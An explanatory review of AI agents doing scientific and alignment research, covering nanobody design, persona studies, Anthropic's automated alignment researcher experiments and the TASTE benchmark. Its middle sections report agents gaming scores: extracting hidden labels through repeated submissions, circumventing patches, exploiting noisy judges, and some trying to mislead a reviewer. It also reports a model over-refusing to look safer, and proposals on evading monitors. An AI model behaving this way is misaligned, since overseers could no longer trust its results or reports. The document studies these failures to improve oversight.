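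The researchers asked the Virtual Lab to design molecules that bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) reports that the agents chose nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, partly because smaller molecules are easier to model on a computer. In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain that the agents set up a procedure for mutating four known nanobodies. A protein language model called ESM estimated which mutations were plausible, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the mutated nanobody would fit the virus, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The procedure then used a weighted score to select 92 designs.

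Scientists made the proteins and tested them in a laboratory. More than 90% of the designs produced soluble proteins, and two gained new binding ability. One bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 as well as the original strain. The other bound to JN.1, unlike the nanobody it was derived from. These are real results that outsiders can check, but binding is only an early step towards a treatment. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers still need to test whether the nanobodies neutralize the virus, how long they last in the body and whether they are safe.

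People wrote only about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions, but that figure understates their influence, because a short instruction such as "use AlphaFold" could matter more than pages of discussion. People also chose the problem, ruled out ideas that would cost too much to test, and added tools the agents requested. A review of an early version on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, notes that they also had to fix file errors and problems with running the tools.

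The evidence that the personas mattered is weak. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that the project's leaders got better results from agents with different roles than from one agent working alone, but that comparison changes the number of agents as well as their roles. Kim and colleagues describe a more useful comparison, in which groups of generic agents repeated themselves and often failed to agree on a good strategy. However, they give no figures, and they were commenting on the project, not reporting the original experiment. As with Kulkarni's panel of reviewers, a proper ablation (removing one part of a system to see what it contributes) would remove only the roles.

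Running that test with laboratory results alone would be expensive. Two of 92 designs succeeded, a rate of about 2%, and reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would require testing about 1,000 designs from each version of the team. Biologists could instead compare the teams' plans without knowing which team had used roles. This would cost less, but their ratings would have the same weaknesses that the execution study revealed.

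Google's Co-Scientist also divides scientific work among several agents. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of such systems, credits it with proposing and validating new uses of existing drugs against acute myeloid leukemia. This is further evidence that AI can propose useful hypotheses, but it doesn't show whether giving the agents different roles helped. Si and colleagues also note that earlier projects of this kind had tested only one or two AI ideas each, too few to estimate how often such ideas succeed.

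### Changing only the persona

The usual advice is still to assign a role. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), another survey, states that expert identities help "sharpen creative output". Some of the support comes from users' impressions. *PersonaFlow* (2024) reports that people who consulted more simulated experts also rated the resulting research questions more creative (r = 0.37), but people who were more engaged in the task may have both consulted more experts and given higher ratings.

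Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the proposals themselves. They compared five kinds of group: groups with no defined roles, early-career researchers working as equals, experts from different fields, junior researchers led by a senior expert, and a mix of career levels. Each kind held 50 discussions on each of 20 topics.

Their main measure of diversity was the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. It starts with a table K of the similarities between all n proposals:

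V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. If 50 proposals consist of five unrelated ideas, each repeated ten times, V is 5. The score agreed with expert judgments of diversity in 87% of pairwise comparisons.

The early-career groups produced the most diverse ideas, with a diversity score of 8.08, and the experts from different fields produced the least diverse, with 4.65. The experts scored slightly higher on quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Their ideas were less diverse than those of the group without roles, although people usually assemble such a team to get a wider range of ideas. A researcher who can recognize a good idea might still prefer the early-career groups, despite their lower quality score.

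When Chen and colleagues had all the agents talk as equals, senior personas produced more diverse proposals than junior ones, so telling a model to be a junior researcher doesn't necessarily make it more original. They conclude that diversity collapses when expertise is combined with hierarchy. In the groups with a leader, the prompts told the junior agents to follow the senior expert, so their agreement is partly due to those instructions.

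Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, changed one role at a time. GPT-4o mini proposed ideas, criticized them and revised them, either as a standard "AI researcher" throughout or with a specialist such as "Physics-AI" in one of the roles. They measured the share of ideas that weren't near-duplicates:

| Arrangement | Share of distinct ideas |
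|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% |
| One round of self-criticism | 77% |
| One round, specialist critic | 76% |
| One round, specialist proposer | 81% |
| Three rounds of self-criticism | 85% |

Giving the proposer a specialty increased variety a little, but two more rounds of ordinary self-criticism increased it more. When GPT-4 ranked proposals written with a specialist critic against those from ordinary self-criticism, the specialist critic's proposals took 55% of the top ten places. Across seven topics, that is only three or four places out of 70 more than an even split, so the apparent improvement in quality could easily be chance. Ueda and colleagues conclude that varied critics make ideas more feasible, but they didn't score feasibility separately, and no people rated the proposals.

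Assigning each agent a research topic has a larger effect on variety. Zhong and colleagues told agents in one condition only that they were researchers in the area, and in another gave each agent a topic. For Qwen3.8-27B in machine-learning systems, the topics raised the diversity of ideas from 32 to 74 on a scale of 0 to 100, where the human papers scored 85. But the topics brought the proposals only slightly closer to the methods that researchers went on to use. The proposals covered 1.4% of the content of the human papers, up from 1.0%, while the human papers covered 13.6% of each other's.

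Prompts can also encourage originality without assigning a role. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts based on creativity methods, using design problems such as an irrigation system. One approach has the model list ideas, sort them into categories and then think of ideas outside those categories. Some of these simple prompts made the ideas more original, as measured by their distance from the models' usual answers, but different models still tended to produce similar ideas. A persona meant to make research ideas more original should therefore have to do better than a plain instruction to avoid obvious ideas.

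## AI agents working on measurable safety problems

In Si and colleagues' execution study, people needed weeks to carry out a single idea. If a program can score the result, an AI agent can carry out an idea, drop it if it fails and try another the same day. Anthropic calls agents that propose, run and analyze alignment experiments automated alignment researchers (AARs). Its staff and research fellows published two large tests of AARs, in April and August 2026. Both used problems with a numerical score, so they don't show whether agents would do as well on fuzzy tasks.

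### A strong student with a weak teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In this setup, a small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

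The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. In the main task, they had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. If the student does worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

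Each agent worked in its own closed environment, without access to the correct labels. The agents shared their findings on a forum, uploaded code for one another, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Over five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

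The agents had several advantages in this comparison. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The human researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent and combine methods freely. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set (data used to choose between methods), so the score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new data. Even with these advantages, the gap between the agents' and the humans' scores is large enough to make the result interesting.

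### One of the discovered methods

One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels:

1. The program shows the untrained student each pair of replies and records how strongly it favors one over the other. It repeats this with several prompt wordings and with the replies in both orders.
2. For each pair, it notes how confident the teacher was, which reply the student favored on average, how much the student's preference varied, and whether the two models agreed.
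3. It fits a statistical model of the teacher's errors, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on these features.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the student's opinion by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that each reply is the better one.
5. It trains the student on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
6. It uses the trained student's opinion to estimate the teacher's errors again and recalculate the probabilities, and then does another round of training.

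Suppose the student's own opinion gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picked B. If the teacher is right about 60% of pairs like this one, the chance that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

and the program mostly overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right about 90% of such pairs, the chance falls to 31%, and the program mostly accepts its label.

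The parts of this method are familiar. The loop in the last two steps is expectation-maximization, which statisticians have used for decades. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive, and spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to invent them. They describe one of the others, which selects training examples by how well the teacher's labels fit the student's internal representations, as "alien". They don't report searching for earlier versions of these methods, so it is uncertain how new any of them are.

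When the teacher seems unreliable, the correction method uses the student's own opinion instead. This works if the student knows the right answer and gives it when asked. But a student that deliberately gave false answers would corrupt its own training labels, which is one of the things people worry about in supervising smarter systems.

### Results on other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on math and coding tasks, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They retuned the settings but didn't change the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on math but reduced performance on code. It relied on the student's judgments before training,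 which were much less accurate for code than for math.

The label-correcting method did not help at production scale. When Wen and colleagues used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which replies people find helpful, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too simply, by having the model answer only "A" or "B", and they tested only this one method. Still, the agents had found a method that suited two particular small models, and their score did not reward them for finding one that worked elsewhere.

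### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. On the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which models were more often right.

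Other hacks exploited the scoring server. An agent could submit its predictions, change one of them and submit again. With 1,000 test examples, changing one answer from A to B raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points if B is right and lowers it by 0.1 if A is right, so the new score reveals the label. Agents picked the five examples they were least sure about and extracted their labels this way. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the copy that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

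None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the environment, but the agents found ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The shortcuts on math and code also worked on the study's second test sets, which contained different or harder problems, so a standard test of generalization would not have revealed them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method from such agents on entirely new datasets.

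### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader set of problems and guarded the scoring more carefully. They chose ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, among them deception, power seeking, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

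Four agents first wrote a survey of earlier methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper about its first choice. It had to finish the paper before testing the method, so it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules prohibited using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

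A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five scores. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it closes nothing on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero, however well it does on the others. This discourages methods that fix only one version of the problem.

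The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the method that led the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations meant to provoke bad behavior and another scores the conversation. Petri was a cleaner test because the main experiments did not optimize for it. The selected methods reduced the bad behavior for nearly every failure and conversation length, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

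Scoring several benchmarks at once mattered. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model's performance barely changed on one and got worse on the other.

For two failures, they also audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

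| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in behavior in the audits came by the middle of the leaderboard. The agents' later work raised the benchmark scores but improved that behavior little, if at all. Chen and colleagues had only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the improvement had stopped or was continuing slowly.

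The evidence that the training did no harm is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, math or following instructions. But the tests were small, and a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points before they rejected the method. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In a web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that the winning methods preserve general capability. The paper's wording, "largely preserves", fits these numbers better.

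Models can also look safer by refusing more. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behavior at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The method with the highest score, 48.0, produced a model that refused too many harmless requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected it. They rejected 73 methods in this run, 69 of which failed the refusal check. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6.

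In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 had optimized the Petri score directly, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace a company's whole alignment process.

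### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues carried out the ideas and scored them by the same rules. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it.

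The researchers could not run their methods and revise them, whereas the agents made about 150 scored attempts at each failure. Some of the agents' lead therefore comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, the same bias that favored Khan and colleagues' role prompts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls this effect of selecting by an imperfect score the "overfitting tax", and it grows with the number of attempts. This bias can't explain the audit results, because Chen and colleagues didn't use the audits to choose the winner.

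The scoring also disadvantaged anyone with a single attempt. A human idea scored zero if it did not improve every benchmark or if it failed the check on general abilities, and for three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero. An agent whose idea scored zero could find out which benchmark had not improved and revise the idea in the next round.

For deception, the agents closed 82% of the gap in the main run, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. The best human proposal must have closed around 60% of the gap or more, because Anthropic puts the agents' best method 20% ahead of it. Both methods train the model to give the same answer under pressure as in a neutral conversation, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' method adds a useful refinement to this idea, though not a different theory of deception. It includes pairs of examples that differ only in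 whether a statement planted in the prompt is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting everything.

Chen and colleagues therefore treat this as support for a division of labor rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them. The argument is partly about price, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers earned $150 an hour. A closer comparison would give researchers the same computers as the agents and let them see their scores.

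### Cheating with a monitor in place

The August agents had fewer ways to cheat. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract labels by changing one answer at a time. The operating system also blocked their access to the held-out data. After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

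Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a prohibited plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the winning method.

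The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognized. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. A model that concealed them would be harder to catch.

Researchers at Arcadia Impact, another group that runs automated alignment experiments, describe similar behavior in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. They had four to six Claude agents work on a task with a leaderboard for about 16 hours. One task was to gather evidence for a blog post, which an LLM judge scored. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers then asked for good science, but the agents kept following the original instruction to maximize the score. In a later run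 of the task, one agent restarted with an empty memory and began collecting real data, but went back to trying to maximize its score when it lost first place.

In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, after which the score was no longer useful. They then devised harder tests and used them to find a better method. A second run went much the same way. In these cases the scoring seems to have affected the agents' conduct more than appeals to research values did. Telling an agent that it is a conscientious scientist may therefore have little effect if the same prompt includes an instruction to maximize a number, though Arcadia Impact didn't test that.

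### When a research direction helps

Both Anthropic studies tested whether agents do better with an assigned research direction. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, they suggested that one agent use interpretability tools and that another give some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents without directions progressed more slowly and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, compared with 0.97 for the team with directions.

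The agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues measured this by sorting the ideas into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three each work on a different family, H is about 1.4 bits. The entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions, but not in the team with them.

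More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas for the agents to carry out. Many of these ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted time they could have spent on other ideas once early signs of failure appeared. The pool was also heavily skewed toward self-training. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also hurt performance. Agents free to choose their own steps often ran a small experiment first to check an assumption. These findings come from development logs, not full-scale comparisons, but they are a reason to be cautious about long expert prompts that prescribe how the expert works.

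In August, Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each started from one researcher's full proposal and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. In seven runs on jailbreaks, they also gave the five agents in a team five different human ideas. The entropy started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 when all five agents shared one idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Later in the runs, entropy was near 0.4 bits whether the agents had five ideas, one or none. The teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

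The studies used "direction" to mean different things. In the April study, a direction was a hint that left the agent to work out a method, while in the August study it was a complete proposal that the agent was told to implement faithfully before changing. The August agents could then abandon the idea if something else clearly worked better, which may be why detailed proposals didn't hurt them the way ready-made ideas had hurt the April agents.

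The teams without directions also had different resources in April and August. In August, every team began with a literature survey, and each agent searched the web and ranked several candidates before choosing one. The April agents had background knowledge and some baseline methods but no comparable survey, so a researcher's proposal had less to add in August.

The problems may also have differed in how much variety helped. In April, the agents' default approach was not the best one, so pushing them toward other approaches helped. In August, the default was often a well-tested method from the literature that could be improved over many rounds, and teams that started with something else ended up using it anyway. Chance may also explain part of the April result, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind. When Chen and colleagues repeated some of their conditions, the results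 varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure.

Outside these two studies, the evidence on variety is also mixed. *FML-bench* (2025) compared several systems that do machine-learning research and found that, among those using the same language model, the ones that explored more widely tended to do better. When the system stayed the same and the language model changed, variety was not decisive. In August, the agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. But they made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, before most teams had settled on one kind of method. The most efficient use of directions may therefore be to spread agents out at the start, especially when nobody knows which approach is best.

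### Familiar methods and a filter for novelty

The August agents mostly improved methods that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, however, the agents switched from one standard training method to another when the second worked better.

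The agents' winning sycophancy method combined two known techniques. It used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes, to push a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the original model to match the steered copy's answers. The combination mattered. In a run limited to training on example answers, with any data the agents could construct under the main rules, they closed 4.5% of the gap. They closed 18.7% when they could also train a model to match the full output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restriction on method. This is useful engineering, though the case that it is sound and worth acting on is stronger than the case that it is new.

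Other research systems show a similar pattern. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared proposals from several AI systems and found that the systems designed to carry out their own ideas produced the most feasible proposals. One of these systems, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original ones. Adding agents may not be enough to make the ideas more original. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow areas, and suggests that the models themselves could be the cause.

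Chen and colleagues tried to force the agents out of these areas. Before an agent could train a model, a judge running on Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web and rated, from 1 to 100, how surprising the proposed method would be to someone who knew the literature. It approved only methods rated above 60. An agent could revise and resubmit a rejected proposal any number of times.

| Winning method | Novelty without filter | Novelty with filter | Best human idea |
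|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | 36 |
| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | 41 |

On this scale, a score of about 40 marks the border between an obvious combination of standard techniques and a sensible but less obvious one. A score in the 60s means most researchers would not have thought to try the method. Some of the increase came from the experiment's design, since the filter excluded low ratings and agents could resubmit without limit to satisfy the judge. The ratings also come from language models, and unlike in Gupta and Pruthi's study, no human experts checked them by looking for disguised copies.

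On the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing, the novel methods beat the ordinary runs on sycophancy and matched them on power seeking. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one. The novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training, despite its higher benchmark score. With only one filtered run for each failure, it is hard to tell how often novelty would help. But the filtered search found a better method for power seeking that the ordinary search had missed, so a team with cheap experiments and a good independent audit could reasonably run both kinds of search.

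### Neither study tested an identity

These results show that AI agents can do useful safety research when a score tracks the goal reasonably well. They don't show whether telling an agent to be a safety researcher improves its work, because neither study compared agents with and without an assigned identity. "Automated alignment researcher" is Anthropic's name for the whole system, including the tools, the forum and the scoring.

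Akhbari, who separates an agent's role from the material it starts with, describes the nine agents in the April study as having the same role and counts the research directions as starting material. The improvement from directions therefore came from telling agents where to look, not from differences in identity.

The prompts in the August study support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues report that each agent's briefing defined the failure, explained the scoring, listed the benchmarks with the model's current scores, mentioned a held-out test and set out the rules. None of these parts assigned the agent an identity. When a team started from a human idea, the prompt attributed it to "an experienced alignment researcher". This credited the idea's author, not the agent, with expertise, and the teams did no better as a result.

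Giving agents different personas might lead them to try different approaches, as the April directions did. Ueda and colleagues found some gain in variety but didn't test the ideas in experiments. Such a test would be fairly cheap with the August setup. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, so 30 teams with an expert persona and 30 without would cost at most about $58,000 in model fees, plus computing time. Adding teams with vague research directions, with and without the persona, would show whether the persona adds anything once agents know where to start.

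## Tests of judgment on safety research that is hard to measure

Anthropic's agents could try about 150 methods for each alignment failure because a program scored every attempt. Researchers can't use a program to decide whether a proposed study of scheming is worth four months of two people's time, so they rely on taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Tests of these skills have produced very different results. The best model barely beat guessing at picking the better of two safety proposals, but a newer model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts.

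### Building a test from researchers' preferences

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals that other models later judged. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Opus read each one and inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why defenses against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail in deployment. Baig and colleagues removed questions that were vague or revealed the human researcher's idea, added some of their own, and ended with 45 questions.

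Opus then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. An LLM judge kept the best one from every group of four and rated the remaining 20 by how closely they resembled any of the human proposals. An agent used these ratings to choose three good but different proposals per question, and Opus rewrote each ten times so that a judge could pick the best version. Baig and colleagues think that selecting for resemblance to human work made the proposals better but less original.

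One of the resulting 135 proposals is to test whether a model that works inside a monitoring system picks up clues that help it evade the monitor. The experiment would compare attacks by a model that knows only the system's written rules, one that has also seen transcripts of its earlier work there, and one that knows the exact settings. If even the exact settings don't help, the clues don't matter in that environment. By the standard set out earlier, the proposal is testable and not pastiche.

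Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

The first round of scores was almost useless as a standard, because when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences researchers held with strong confidence. Averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have done more than cancel out random errors. Baig and colleagues had a language model classify 129 disagreements, and it attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would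 generalize, and 21% to different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A short conversation can correct a misreading, but the other two kinds of disagreement can persist between careful experts.

To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer for each. Researchers from outside the discussion agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate often combines one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement for the 50 pairs in which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

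Both figures apply to pairs chosen for being clear, so they overstate how often researchers would agree about ordinary proposals. A single researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so they heavily reflect one person's taste.

### How good the proposals were

The researchers' scores are also direct evidence about the quality of AI-generated safety ideas, because the scale compared them with the work of people at different career stages:

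| Score | Meaning | Share of 1,071 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typical idea from a language model | 14% |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, weak for a person | 35% |
| 3 | Something a research fellow might pitch over lunch | 37% |
| 4 | A research fellow on a good day | 12% |
| 5 | An experienced full-time researcher | 2% |

About half the ratings put a proposal at the level of a research fellow or higher, but only one in fifty put it at the level of an experienced researcher. The proposals were the best three of 80 attempts at each question, so Opus's typical output was presumably worse. Researchers were also told to overlook problems that a team could easily fix, such as a poor choice of dataset, so a score of 3 means a promising start rather than a finished plan. They knew that a model had written everything they read, and the scale described low scores as typical of language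 models, which may have influenced their ratings.

In a separate exercise, researchers preferred the AI proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time, and to proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote without the elaborate procedure about as often. But the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time, so these results may be mostly noise. Even reliable ratings couldn't have isolated the effect of the role, because the procedure gave Opus many other instructions besides telling it that it was an alignment researcher.

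Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial in December 2025. They generated 40 proposals with a different system, chose the best two themselves, and entered them in the real selection for the fellowship without telling the selectors that a model had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, competing against proposals by professional safety researchers. Nobody noticed that either was AI-generated.

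The last-placed proposal was about making a model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answer. It sorted possible format changes into four categories and proposed testing examples of each on existing benchmarks. The middle-ranked proposal was about whether an agent could hide bad behavior from a second model that summarizes its reasoning, for instance by burying the suspicious part in a long harmless passage. Baig and colleagues don't give the selectors' reasons, but they later warned in their prompts for TASTE that inventing categories is the most common and most damaging habit in proposals from language models. The trial shows that a model and a human selector can together produce a competitive proposal, but two hand-picked entries are not enough to show how often that happens.

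### How well models picked the better proposal

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. They showed each pair in both orders, with and without the original question, and averaged the answers. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and Kimi K3 scored 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, about what guessing would give.

With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. The standard error of a 60% score is

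√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, or about ten percentage points. Fable 5's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, but some proposals appear in ten of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would still have averaged about 60%. Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time. But both results come from the same 92 pairs.

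The size of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is uncertain too. Four proposals account for 40 of the pairs. Without those pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to about eight.

When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to judge on that basis, and this caused some of their errors. Fable 5 scored 31% on these 18 pairs when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. On the 74 pairs with two different questions, it scored 69% with the questions visible, compared with 76% for the researchers. The habit of following a user's request closely, which is useful in an assistant, may therefore make models worse at judging research.

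Baig and colleagues also asked models which proposal in each pair was more important, easier to carry out, or newer. Fable 5's judgments of importance correlated strongly with its own choices (r = 0.75) but only weakly with the researchers' (r = 0.23). Its judgments of novelty correlated somewhat more strongly with the researchers' choices (r = 0.36) and very little with its own (r = 0.12). The other four models in this analysis showed a similar pattern. Telling a model to give novelty more weight might therefore improve its choices, though a fair test would need new pairs.

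### Time, instructions and roles

A commenter on LessWrong objected that TASTE gave neither the researchers nor the models enough resources. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Judging novelty requires knowledge of earlier work, and 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them lacked that knowledge. More time and a search tool might change either group's scores, so TASTE is better evidence about quick impressions than about considered judgment.

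Another commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed the proposals while the models had not. One of TASTE's authors replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated discussion, but conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Since the researchers' solo judgments agreed only 53% of the time, TASTE can't show that a model is worse than one researcher working alone.

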